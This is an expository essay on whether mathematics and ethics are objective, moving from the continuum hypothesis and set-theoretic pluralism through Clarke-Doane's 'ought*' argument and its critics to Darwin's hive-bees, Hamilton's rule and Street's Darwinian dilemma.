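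Cantor called the size of the set of whole numbers ℵ₀ (aleph-zero). The next infinite sizes are ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The continuum hypothesis is his conjecture that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers, so no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. David Hilbert put it first on his 1900 list of unsolved problems.

Two later results, explained in Asperó and Schindler's *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2025), showed that the standard axioms can't be used to settle it. In 1938 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel started with a universe of sets that satisfies the axioms and kept only the sets he could build in stages, using a formula to define each new set from earlier ones. The resulting universe, called L, still satisfies ZFC, and the continuum hypothesis is true in it. So nobody can disprove the hypothesis from ZFC, unless ZFC is inconsistent.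 In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method for adding new sets to a universe, and used it to add so many real numbers that the hypothesis became false. So nobody can prove it from ZFC either. With forcing, mathematicians can give the reals size ℵ₂, ℵ₃₅ or almost any larger size.

This resembles Beltrami's result, and some mathematicians conclude that the continuum hypothesis has no answer beyond what the axioms imply. Most set theorists disagree, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021). They think that the reals have a definite size and that ZFC is incomplete, so they are looking for a new axiom.

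### Forcing axioms against Ultimate L

One group favours forcing axioms. The rough idea is that if Cohen's method could produce a certain kind of object, then such an object already exists. Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced the strongest axiom of this type, Martin's Maximum, in the 1980s. It implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers. Supporters also value forcing axioms for their usefulness, and in Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians*, the mathematician Justin Moore praises them as tools that ordinary mathematicians can use.

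In the 1990s the American set theorist Hugh Woodin proposed a different axiom, called (\*), that also implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. For decades people suspected that it was incompatible with Martin's Maximum. Asperó and Schindler (2021) proved in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's axiom (\*)* that a slightly stronger version of Martin's Maximum implies (\*). Schindler took this as a sign that "maybe people got something right".

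This differs from the agreement among Perrin's methods, which would have given a different number if molecules had been heavier. If there had really been ℵ₁ real numbers, the implication from one axiom to the other would still have held, so it is hard to say what would have happened differently. The Harvard set theorist Peter Koellner points out that the implication could also count against Martin's Maximum, if (\*) turns out to be implausible.

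Woodin himself no longer believes (\*). He now thinks the continuum hypothesis is true, and hopes to show that there is an "ultimate" version of Gödel's L that allows the enormous infinities Gödel's version excludes. The new axiom, that this Ultimate L contains every set, would settle nearly all the questions that forcing has shown ZFC can't answer. In *Towards an ultimate version of L*, Woodin warned that the evidence for it might be "a prelude to a refutation".

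The dispute was still open in the autumn of 2026. David Asperó and Schindler presented the case for forcing axioms at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July, according to the University of Münster's *Looking back on ICM 2026* (2026). In the written version, they point out that no one has ruled out a limit on the size of the infinities that a universe resembling L can contain. If there is such a limit, Woodin's programme would fail.

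Woodin's conjecture about Ultimate L also faces a newer threat, because it implies his HOD Conjecture. This is roughly the claim that, if certain very large infinities exist, the universe of sets stays close to the part of it that we can define in a particular way. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) describes a new kind of infinity, the ultraexacting cardinals, that conflicts with the HOD Conjecture when combined with one of those large infinities. If the combination is consistent, both conjectures are false. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) still treats this refutation as conditional on the consistency of such combinations.

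### Disagreement about logic

Some mathematicians disagree about the rules of proof as well as the axioms. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, refuse to rely on it.

A short proof shows what is at stake. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power give a rational one? Take √2 to the power √2. If the result is rational, we have our example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again, and the result is exactly 2, so we have our example anyway. A classical mathematician is satisfied. An intuitionist objects that the proof never says which example works, and it assumes that one of the two cases must hold without establishing either. (Other mathematicians later proved that the second case is the right one, so here the intuitionist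 can accept the conclusion for a different reason.)

Part of this disagreement may be verbal. As Jonas explains, an intuitionist who asserts "p or q" means roughly that we can prove p or prove q, and no classical mathematician believes that we can prove or disprove everything. But radical intuitionists call classical reasoning about infinite sets illegitimate or even unintelligible. Brouwer also proved, in his own system, that every function defined on all the numbers from 0 to 1 is continuous. In classical mathematics, a function whose value jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint is a counterexample.

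Even agreement on what follows from a set of axioms depends on a shared logic. Lean's main library includes a form of the axiom of choice, which implies excluded middle, so an intuitionist could reject some of the proofs that Lean accepts. Intuitionists and classical mathematicians can still agree that those proofs obey the classical rules.

### Clarke-Doane's parity argument

Clarke-Doane tries to supply the argument for parity that Putnam left out, by going through the advantages that people usually claim for mathematics.

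The most common claim is that mathematical axioms are self-evident and moral principles are not. Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, accepts that a few axioms look obvious, such as the axiom that sets with the same members are the same set. But that axiom does not imply that any sets exist. The axiom of infinity does, because it is the claim that an infinite set exists, and it is hard to see why that should be self-evident. Another standard axiom implies the existence of sets so huge that the logician George Boolos said of one, "I think it probably doesn't exist."

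The axiom of choice guarantees that for any collection of non-empty sets, even an infinite one, there is a set containing one member from each. With infinitely many pairs of shoes, we could always take the left shoe. No such rule works for pairs of identical socks, but the axiom still guarantees a selection. It also implies that a solid ball can be split into a finite number of pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians came to accept the axiom largely because they needed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Math's Final Axiom Proved So Controversial* (2026). The set theorist Joan Bagaria compares working without it to doing mathematics "with your hands tied behind your back". That is a good reason to use the axiom, but people also defend moral rules as useful.

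A proof only takes us from axioms to theorems, so it doesn't give mathematics an advantage over ethics either. If causing needless pain is wrong, and bear-baiting causes needless pain, then bear-baiting is wrong. That logic is as secure as any in mathematics. People who reject the conclusion will reject one of the assumptions, just as people who dislike the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one ball can be taken apart and reassembled into two balls of the same size, can reject the axiom of choice.

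Evidence from science seems more promising, since physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe and never seem to need moral principles. But physics uses only part of mathematics. Even Quine, who thought that science justifies our belief in numbers, dismissed the larger infinities of ZFC as "mathematical recreation". Paul Horwich argues that mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than ethical ones because they gain support when scientists use them to describe physical things such as spacetime. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that modern physics provides no clear line between the mathematical and the physical. This makes it harder to say which mathematics science supports, but it gives ethics no comparable support, so the parity between mathematics and ethics looks weakest here.

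Clarke-Doane's remaining point is that we could easily have accepted different axioms. If there is only one true set theory, and we might well have believed another, it seems lucky that we got it right. Well-informed people have in fact preferred other axioms. The set theorists Ronald Jensen and Keith Devlin both found it attractive to suppose that Gödel's L contains every set, which would make the continuum hypothesis true. Cohen thought that mathematicians' attitudes to the foundations were "greatly influenced by their training and their environment". Much of the agreement on ZFC therefore has the same explanation as the long agreement on the Copenhagen version of quantum mechanics, namely that people learned it from their teachers. (Clarke-Doane has an evolutionary version of this argument too.)

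### Agreed observations and disputed intuitions

Defenders of the axioms can reply that scientific laws are not self-evident either. Bertrand Russell and Gödel both thought we should judge axioms as we judge laws of nature, by their consequences. We believe a law because it accounts for what we observe, and we might believe an axiom because it accounts for what seems true in simpler cases. For example, the axiom of choice implies that any two sets are either the same size or one is bigger than the other, which most people find plausible. We have to weigh that against its implication that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original.

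Ash and Clarke-Doane accept this account of how mathematicians justify axioms, but they think it shows that mathematics differs from science. Most astronomers believe in dark matter, and a few would rather change the law of gravity, but both groups accept the same measurements of how galaxies rotate. Even in the foundations of physics, experts who disagree accept the same experimental results. At one workshop on quantum mechanics, 13 experts voted for the Copenhagen interpretation, 8 for the many-worlds interpretation and 9 for other views, while 18 chose none of these or were undecided.

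In the foundations of mathematics, people disagree about the data as well. Boolos found sets that are members of themselves "pathological", while the logician Peter Aczel regarded them as an exciting idea that mathematics ought to be able to express. Neither can point to a measurement that the other accepts. A colour-blind scientist who sees colours differently from her colleagues concludes that her own eyes are unusual. Set theorists with unusual intuitions rarely draw a similar conclusion about themselves, and Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that they have no reason to. In this respect the foundations of mathematics are more like philosophy than physics.

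The contrast is convincing for large infinite sets, but Ash and Clarke-Doane also apply it to elementary arithmetic, where I find it less convincing. They cite the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who denies that every whole number has a next one, and Edward Nelson, who distrusted a standard method of proving things about all numbers at once. But both objected to claims about infinitely many numbers, and neither proposed a different answer to 7 + 8. They also cite the philosopher Mark Balaguer, who denies that "4 is even" is true, but only because he doubts that there are any numbers. If Minsky is right that ordinary counting has no simple rivals, we would expect this pattern of wide agreement on small sums and disputes about the infinite.

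### Pluralism, and why arithmetic is an exception

If experts can disagree about axioms without any shared data to settle it, that seems to count against mathematical realism. Pluralism is one way to keep realism. On this view there are many kinds of set, just as there are many kinds of line, and each consistent set theory is true of its own kind. The continuum hypothesis is true of some universes of sets and false of others. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins, who defends a view like this, says that the question is already settled because we know in great detail how the hypothesis can hold and how it can fail.

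Pluralism also means that we didn't need luck to arrive at true beliefs about axioms. If we had grown up with other axioms, our beliefs would still have been true, but they would have been about different things, which Ash and Clarke-Doane call "shmets" instead of sets. Mathematics would then be independent of us but not objective in Clarke-Doane's sense, because two people who seemed to disagree about an axiom could both be right. The remaining question is the practical one of which kind of set is most useful for the task at hand.

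On this view, aliens who accepted different axioms would not threaten convergence, because they would be studying a different part of mathematics, as Rescher's porpoises studied a different part of physics. We should expect them to agree with us about what follows from our axioms if they considered them, but we would have no particular reason to expect them to start from the same axioms.

Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic because pluralists need the idea of consistency to say which theories are true of something, and whether a theory is consistent is itself a question about arithmetic. Gödel showed that we can assign a number to every proof, so that "these axioms never lead to 0 = 1" becomes a claim that no number of a certain kind exists. He also showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove this claim about themselves. So if they are consistent,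 we could add the claim that they do lead to 0 = 1 without producing a contradiction.

A pluralist about arithmetic would have to accept the resulting theory as true of its own kind of number. Whether the axioms were consistent would then depend on which numbers we meant, and pluralists could no longer give a single answer about which theories describe something. Clarke-Doane illustrates the problem with a computer that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 and stops if it finds one. Surely there is a definite answer to whether the computer would ever stop.

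Asperó and Schindler ask anyone who draws a line like this, "Where should we stop and why?" They point out that some simple truths about whole numbers are hard to justify without infinite sets, that facts about those sets depend on still larger ones, and that the continuum hypothesis is settled quite early in this sequence. But needing infinite sets to justify a claim about whole numbers doesn't imply that there is only one correct universe of sets. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its denial to ZFC also doesn't let us prove any new statements about whole numbers. So Clarke-Doane's line between arithmetic and the rest seems defensible, at least for the continuum hypothesis.

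Pluralism also raises a problem in physics. Physicists describe space and time using sets of points, and whether a particular set exists can depend on which set theory is used. Ash and Clarke-Doane accept that, if pluralism is true, some questions about the fine structure of space have no single answer, which many realists would find hard to believe.

### Enoch's analogy and Jonas's objection

The philosopher David Enoch, who defends moral realism, uses mathematics to argue that disagreement does not threaten it. When two people disagree about a sum, we assume that at least one of them has made a mistake, and we don't doubt that there is a right answer. Enoch thinks a moral realist can treat moral disagreement the same way. People hold many strange but consistent views about physics and mathematics, and we don't take this to refute realism about either.

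This works well for sums, where we can find the mistake by checking the working, but less well for the continuum hypothesis. Woodin found a mistake in Asperó and Schindler's first attempt at their proof, in 2012, and they withdrew it. But he praises the published version, according to Quanta Magazine, and still thinks the hypothesis is true, so correcting the mistake did not end the disagreement. Jonas argues that the analogy fails for such cases, because a mathematical realist doesn't have to say anyone has made a mistake. If pluralism is right, the two sides are exploring different parts of mathematical reality, and their dispute is about which part is more interesting or useful.

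Jonas then asks whether moral realists could say the same. Suppose Peter thinks a man who murdered for pleasure should be executed, and Mary thinks he should be imprisoned for life. Both could be right only if Peter's view were true in one moral universe and Mary's in another. If these universes are just the values of different cultures, moral truth depends on what people think, which realists deny. If they are sets of facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a realist will say that only one set is correct. Either way, moral judgments are supposed to guide what people do in the actual world, where there is only one murderer and the court cannot both execute him and keep him in prison for life.

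Many mathematicians reject pluralism, but Jonas replies that mathematical disagreement is compatible with realism as long as pluralism is coherent. That is enough to show that mathematical realists have a way to reconcile their realism with disagreement that moral realists lack. But pluralism doesn't help a realist like Woodin, who believes in a single universe of sets and so has to say that half of his most expert colleagues are wrong about it. Enoch could fairly claim that moral realism is no worse off than Woodin's realism about sets.

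Clarke-Doane agrees with Jonas that what to do with the murderer demands one answer. But he does not think this rules out pluralism about moral facts, since there might be several kinds of "ought", each with its own truths, and the court would still have to decide which to act on.

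## Two communities with different meanings of "ought"

If there are several kinds of "ought", as Clarke-Doane suggests, people who know all about them still have to decide which to act on. For example, a runaway mine cart is about to kill five miners. If somebody pulls a lever, the cart will switch to a side track and kill one miner instead. A human and an alien are standing at the lever, and we can stipulate that we ought to pull it.

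The alien's community has a different word, which we can write as "ought\*", and it uses this word just as we use "ought". Its members teach their children to do what they ought\* to do, blame people who don't, and feel guilty when they fail. But nobody ought\* to kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save, so the human and the alien ought\* not to pull the lever. (Readers who think we ought not to pull it can swap the two words, and the argument will be the same.)

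### Moral Twin Earth

The case derives from Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment that the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons first presented in 1991. They adapted it from Putnam, who had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid its inhabitants call "water" is not H₂O but another chemical, XYZ. When an Earthling says "water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is XYZ", both are right, and once they learn the chemistry they have nothing to argue about.

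The philosopher Richard Boyd thought moral words get their meaning much as "water" does, so that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word. Horgan and Timmons supposed that on Earth this property concerns the consequences of actions, while on Moral Twin Earth it concerns obedience to certain duties. If Boyd is right, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argue about the lever are both speaking truly about different properties, so they don't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons thought the two plainly do disagree, and concluded that Boyd's theory is false.

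Not everybody shares this intuition. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story leaves out too much and loses its force once someone fills in the details. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuition against another critic, Jorn Sonderholm, who tried to debunk it. Clarke-Doane's version avoids this dispute by letting the two communities mean different things and both speak truly. He then asks what is left to decide.

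### Two true beliefs and one lever

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane begins with moral pluralism, the view that there are many moral-like properties, all of them real and independent of human minds and languages. Pluralism about sets requires a great many extra sets, but moral pluralism seems to assume less, because it adds only properties of familiar things such as people and actions. For example, an action can have the property of saving the most lives or the property of not killing anybody, and it is hard to deny that both properties exist.

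Applied to the lever, his argument runs as follows:

1. If moral pluralism is true, "we ought to pull the lever" and "we ought\* not to pull the lever" can both be true. They don't contradict each other, because they are about different properties.
2. In geometry, a discovery like this ends the matter. Once we know that the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, we can only ask which lines we are talking about.
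3. At the lever, the matter does not end there. Someone who knows both truths still has to pull the lever or leave it alone.
4. No further normative fact (a fact about what is right, rational or reasonable) answers this question, because each such fact has a starred rival.
5. So no facts, even normative ones, settle what to do.

The fourth step is crucial. Suppose the human asks which of the two is the genuine ought. The answer is "ought", but only because that is what the English word means. Even if an all-knowing linguist told the pair exactly what each of their words refers to, they would be no closer to a decision. Asking which of the two they have most reason to follow doesn't help either, because they have most reason to do what they ought to do, and most reason\* to do what they ought\* to do.

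David Hume argued that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that someone could know every descriptive fact about an action and still wonder whether it was good. Clarke-Doane extends Moore's argument to normative facts. He argues that someone could know that an action was good and still wonder whether to do it.

Clarke-Doane also offers an argument from logic. If a conclusion follows from one premise, it still follows when we add a second. So if "we ought to pull the lever" were enough to settle whether to pull it, it would still be enough after we added "we ought\* not to pull it". But the second premise seems to leave the question open, so the first can't have been enough. He admits that the rule doesn't strictly apply, because a decision is not a statement that could follow from other statements. The rule also fails for evidence that falls short of proof.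 Smoke can be enough to convince us there is a fire until we notice a smoke machine. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the question of pulling the lever seems open to someone who knows both facts.

Clarke-Doane concludes that if the question of what to do remains open and no fact can answer it, then it is not a question of fact. We answer it by making a decision rather than by forming a belief. He takes the phrase "what to do" from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, who thinks that normative statements basically express states of mind such as plans rather than describe facts.

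Realism and objectivity can then each hold without the other. Pluralism about sets is realist but gives up objectivity. Practical questions are objective, although no facts settle them. Nobody can decide whether to pull the lever by saying that pulling it is good in one sense and bad in another, because we can't both pull it and not pull it.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to answer Williams by showing that the world guides our use of general moral terms. Clarke-Doane can grant that it does, and that both communities have moral knowledge, but the two communities will still act differently.

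### Eklund's criticisms

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, raised a closely related problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). In *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020), he agrees that pluralism matters but thinks Clarke-Doane describes it badly.

Eklund points out that the existence of ought\* doesn't make it a serious competitor to ought. It is still true that we ought to pull the lever and false that we ought not to, so a human could reply that what matters is what we ought to do. To show that an extra property need not trouble us, he invents ought+. We ought+ to do whatever we ought to do, except that we never ought+ to help anyone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists if ought does, but its existence makes nobody hesitate to help someone cross on a Thursday.

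Eklund thinks ought\* is troubling because of what he calls its normative role, the part a word plays in deciding how to act. If two words can have the same normative role as a matter of meaning and yet refer to different properties, insisting on ours begins to look dogmatic. The lever case meets this condition, since the aliens use "ought\*" just as we use "ought". A community whose word had this role but referred to ought+ would raise the same problem.

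Eklund also asks why "what to do" should be exempt. If ought has an alternative, perhaps there is also a question of what to do\*. Clarke-Doane thinks this makes no sense, because we can do only one thing. Eklund replies that this helps only if answering the question means making a decision, in which case the argument may show only that people can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it. Many realists already accept that. Clarke-Doane answers that being moved is different from having decided. A man who has decided to give up smoking has settled the question of whether to smoke, even if he still feels a strong urge to light a cigarette.

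Eklund's most damaging criticism concerns objectivity. Each person can do only one thing, so anyone who reaches a decision must reach a single one, which Eklund calls "forced uniqueness". It doesn't follow that different people must reach the same decision, or that any decision is correct independently of what they think. Eklund is right, and this matters for convergence. The fact that the human and the alien can't both get what they want with the lever doesn't make either of them right.

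### Could reality favour one of the concepts?

Many realists believe not only that some moral statements are true, but also that reality itself favours some actions over others. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls them ardent realists. A mere realist can accept that there are facts about ought and facts about ought\* without claiming anything further.

Enoch and the philosopher Tristram McPherson take the more ambitious view in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?* (2016), which describes a community that cares about "schmeasons" where we care about reasons. We say it is bad that its members ignore reasons, and they say it is "schbad" that we ignore schmeasons. Enoch and McPherson argue that a committed realist can break this symmetry by saying that only our community tracks the normative structure of reality.

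They compare the other community to people who use the concept "grue" in place of "green". The American philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a thing as grue, roughly, if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but grue seems a bad way to sort the world.

But experience can show people that they are wrong to expect all emeralds to be grue. They will expect the emeralds they first examine after the date to be blue, and will be surprised when they turn out to be green. The aliens at the lever need never be surprised, because they can predict how many miners will die as accurately as we can.

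Clarke-Doane (2026) asks in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual* whether this supposed privilege is itself normative. If it isn't, it seems irrelevant to the question of what to do. In an example he borrows from Eklund, two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community's word happens to match a neater division in nature, because its members like foods that contain a certain chemical element. That doesn't show they have better taste. If the privilege is normative, the aliens can say their own concept is privileged\*.

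A realist could also accept that our concepts are privileged without trying to explain why. The philosopher Lau offers this as one of two options, the other being to become less ardent. Accepting this without explanation is consistent, but the aliens could also accept without explanation that ought\* is privileged.

### Could both words refer to the same property?

Another reply is that the case is misdescribed. Perhaps any word with the action-guiding role of "ought" refers to the same property, so that "ought\*" means "ought". The word "and" works roughly this way. If foreigners accept a compound sentence exactly when they accept both its parts, the word joining the parts means "and", whatever theories they hold about it. If "ought" is similar, the human and the alien are arguing about one property, and one of them is mistaken.

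*Choosing Normative Concepts* gives this reply the most attention, because Eklund is pessimistic about finding any special privilege. But he has doubts about it too. We can work out from the role of "and" when a sentence containing it is true, but from the role of "ought" we seem to learn only what people tend to do once they accept a sentence containing it. It is hard to see how that could make "ought" refer to saving the most lives rather than to refraining from killing.

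Even if the reply works for "ought", Eklund thinks a similar problem may remain. A third community might have concepts that don't match ours at all. Its members might, for example, judge whole lives by their beauty and have no word for what a person must do on a particular occasion. They would still behave differently from us, and we could still wonder whose concepts to use.

In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson (2018) argues that this theory of meaning does not help to secure ardent realism, and he thinks ardent realists can answer Eklund in another way. Clarke-Doane also thinks the theory is irrelevant, because even if every community's word referred to the same property, that fact about language would not settle whether to pull the lever.

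### McGrath, Berry and Horwich

The philosopher Sarah McGrath objects that some facts settle questions of this general kind, because facts about what will happen settle what to expect. If we know that it will rain tomorrow, we don't also have to decide whether to expect rain. So the idea of a fact that settles what to do at least makes sense.

Clarke-Doane replies that facts about what will happen don't imply what we ought to expect, so it is unclear why they should settle what to expect. He compares this to the case of a logician who accepts "P" and "if P, then Q" but doubts the rule for inferring Q from them. Accepting the premises doesn't settle whether she should make the inference. This doesn't fully answer McGrath, because once we know that it will rain, there does seem to be no question left about whether to expect rain. But that may be because knowing that it will rain already involves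 expecting it. McGrath's example helps the realist only if knowing that we ought to pull the lever similarly involves intending to pull it.

Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, suggests that it might. Perhaps anyone who accepts "I ought to pull the lever", and is neither conflicted nor weak-willed, must intend to pull it if she understands the word "ought". If learning about the aliens made her think again, she would be reconsidering whether she really ought to pull the lever. This describes ordinary deliberation well. Clarke-Doane replies to a similar proposal that if an intention closes the question of what to do, then a commitment has closed it, not a fact. The alien, on learning that it ought\* not to pull the lever, would form the opposite intention in the same way.

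McGrath also suggests that ought may have no rivals, just as some philosophers hold that no slightly different property could compete with consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to be guided by ought at all. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help. We don't also need to know that helping would be good, and checking would be what Williams, in a different context, called "one thought too many".

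McGrath allows that deliberation might work like this. Moral theories would then explain why certain things are the things to do, much as linguists describe the rules of grammar without telling people how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology. But the drowning child example is weak evidence that moral beliefs play no part in deciding, because people can rely on a belief without thinking about it, as experienced drivers do when they keep to the correct side of the road.

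Paul Horwich goes further, suggesting that the truth of moral beliefs may not matter in practice. People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so someone who thinks we ought to pull the lever will pull it either way. Clarke-Doane agrees that moral truth has no practical importance, in the sense that knowing it doesn't settle what to do. He adds that this could explain why moral disagreement lasts. If people who argue about ethics only wanted the truth, we might expect them to admit that they don't know it. They may keep arguing because they want different things done.

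But Horwich's point about belief and action also applies to bridges. A man who believes that a bridge is safe will walk onto it whether or not it is safe. The truth of his belief matters because an unsafe bridge may collapse. A realist needs to say what similarly goes wrong for people who act on false moral beliefs. The obvious answer is that they do what they ought not to do, but the alien at the lever has no particular reason to care about that.

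### Enoch on deliberation

Enoch has a separate argument for realism, which he gives in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). It is modelled on the indispensability argument for numbers, but starts from deliberation where the other starts from science:

1. We cannot give up deliberating about what to do.
2. We cannot deliberate sincerely without believing in normative truths.
3. If we need to believe in something for a project that we cannot give up, we are justified in believing in it.
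4. So we are justified in believing in normative truths.

Enoch supports the second premise by contrasting deliberation with arbitrary picking. When we pick one of two identical tins of soup, we don't suppose either is the right choice. Deciding whether to move a sick parent into a nursing home feels different, because we seem to be trying to discover an answer rather than make one up.

An obvious objection is that needing something is no evidence that it exists. Enoch replies that we trust inference to the best explanation, the reasoning that leads from Perrin's results to molecules, on similar grounds. He says we trust it because we can't give up trying to explain the world.

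The alien also deliberates, which raises a different problem. If it relies on truths about what it ought\* to do, the same argument justifies its belief in those truths. Enoch could say that anyone who deliberates is really asking what they ought to do, but this again assumes that words with the same role refer to the same property. Clarke-Doane would add that truths about ought can't serve the purpose for which Enoch thinks we need them, since someone who knows them still has to decide what to do.

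### When two fully informed species meet

Suppose the human and the alien learn every fact that bears on the lever, including any facts about ought and ought\*, and that neither is weak-willed. The positions then make different predictions:

| Position | Will they share moral beliefs? | Will they act alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Both words refer to one property | Yes, because full information corrects whoever was wrong | Yes, if both act on their judgments about it |
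| Reality privileges one concept (Enoch and McPherson) | Yes, including beliefs about which concept is privileged | Only if both choose to follow the privileged concept |
| Facts don't settle what to do (Clarke-Doane) | Yes, about both ought and ought\* | Only if they happen to decide alike |
| Moral judgments express plans or attitudes (Gibbard) | Not necessarily, because the same facts can leave them with different plans | Not necessarily |

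Clarke-Doane makes the strangest prediction, which is that the human and the alien will agree on every moral statement either can make and still struggle over the lever. Both believe that they ought to pull it and ought\* not to. Clarke-Doane observes that they might as well disagree about whether they ought to kill the one. On this view, complete convergence in moral belief would not guarantee any convergence in conduct.

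The two species could also come to act alike without sharing moral beliefs or being guided by the same concept. The human and the alien could agree on a rule for runaway carts, as part of the kind of mutual restraint Williams expected. The rule might be to toss a coin, or to let the species whose miners are on the tracks decide. They would need to know very little about ought or ought\*, but each would have to prefer a settled rule to fighting over every lever.

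## Darwin's hive-bees: how evolution bears on moral and mathematical belief

The aliens at the lever have their own word "ought\*" only by stipulation. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), described how a species could really come to have moral beliefs unlike ours. He thought that any social animal would acquire a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human. Its social instincts would already lead it to enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help its group. If it had a good memory, it would also feel regret. Hunger passes quickly and is hard to recall afterwards, while the social instinct is always there, so an animal that stole a companion's food would later feel only dissatisfaction at having done so. Once the group had language, its members could make clear how they wanted one another to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

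But Darwin predicted convergence only on having a conscience, not on which acts are wrong. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. These people would still feel torn between impulses and feel remorse when they followed the wrong one.

According to Mogensen's *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014), Darwin's hive-bees upset Victorian critics more than almost anything else in his account of morality. An anonymous writer in the *Edinburgh Review* complained that Darwin had made the sense of right and wrong the product of "a series of accidents". The campaigner Frances Power Cobbe thought he had reduced that sense to the provincial prejudice of one small planet.

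Henry Sidgwick was calmer and felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the hive's population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing baby girls, so he doubted that a clever bee would do better. This reply partly misses the point, because Sidgwick was talking about what a reflective creature would come to think, and most people now condemn infanticide. But most people now also have contraception and enough food, which may explain the change just as well as reflection does.

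### Brothers, sisters and shared genes

Darwin knew nothing about genes. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton used them to explain why animals help some relatives more than others. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread if

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the fraction of genes they share by descent. For human brothers and sisters with the same parents, r is 1/2.

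Bees are different because a male hatches from an unfertilised egg. He has only one set of chromosomes, and passes all of it to every daughter. Two full sisters therefore share everything in the half of their genes that came from their father, and on average half of what came from their mother:

r = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

A brother has no father, so his sister shares genes with him only through their mother:

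r = (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4

Hamilton's rule implies that a worker bee should sacrifice up to three times as much of her own reproductive success to help a full sister as to give a brother the same benefit.

In real hives, a honeybee queen usually mates with ten or more males, so most of her daughters are only half-sisters. With ten fathers who contribute equally, the average relatedness between workers is 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/10) = 0.3, barely more than the 0.25 between a worker and her brother. Food is another reason for workers to get rid of their brothers, the drones. They drive them out in autumn, when the drones have little chance of mating and would eat honey that the colony needs for the winter.

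Hamilton's rule should hold on any planet where animals inherit something like genes. But the value of r depends on how a species reproduces, and the costs and benefits depend on how it lives. The same rule can therefore produce very different family feelings in different species.

### Would alien morality match ours?

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse raised this question in the title of a 1985 essay, "Is rape wrong on Andromeda?", which appeared in the same book as Minsky's and Rescher's essays on aliens. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson, an expert on ants, gave an answer for morality in general. They said it is easy to imagine intelligent aliens who consider cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents highly moral. They thought we might feel the same way if humans had not descended from apes that lived on the savanna.

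Ruse and Wilson's reason was that people inherit biases in how they learn, which the two called epigenetic rules. For example, children who live closely together until they are about six rarely become attracted to each other as adults, even when they are unrelated and others encourage them to marry. Researchers found this in Israeli kibbutzim and in some Chinese households. Children whose parents are siblings are more likely to have inherited diseases, so natural selection favoured the aversion, and most societies then turned it into a moral rule against incest.

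Colour words show a similar bias. When speakers of 20 languages placed their colour terms on a chart, the terms fell into four clusters. The Dani people of New Guinea, who had very few colour words, learned an invented set about twice as fast when it matched those clusters.

Ruse and Wilson concluded that human cultures tend to converge in morality because people with similar biases face similar choices. This explanation, like the one for why people agree that lemons taste sour, gives us no reason to expect other species to agree with us.

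The evidence supports this explanation for incest, but Ruse and Wilson admitted that incest is only a small part of morality. Their possible alien duties are also mostly things that some animals do. Animals that eat their own young have never had to defend doing so to others that disagree, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what Sidgwick's superior bee would think. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, Richards (2019) agrees that our morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Darwin proposed, but argues that a radically different alien morality is impossible.

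### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Ruse thought that evolution also removes the need for moral truth. In a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes in *Debunking Arguments*, Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality. He says people in both would think and act in exactly the same ways.

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street developed this idea into the most widely discussed debunking argument in ethics. She starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, parents who thought they had reason to look after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. She then asks moral realists whether these evolutionary pressures are connected to the moral truth.

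If they say no, then evolution could have given us mostly true moral beliefs only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, which might get there, but only by luck.

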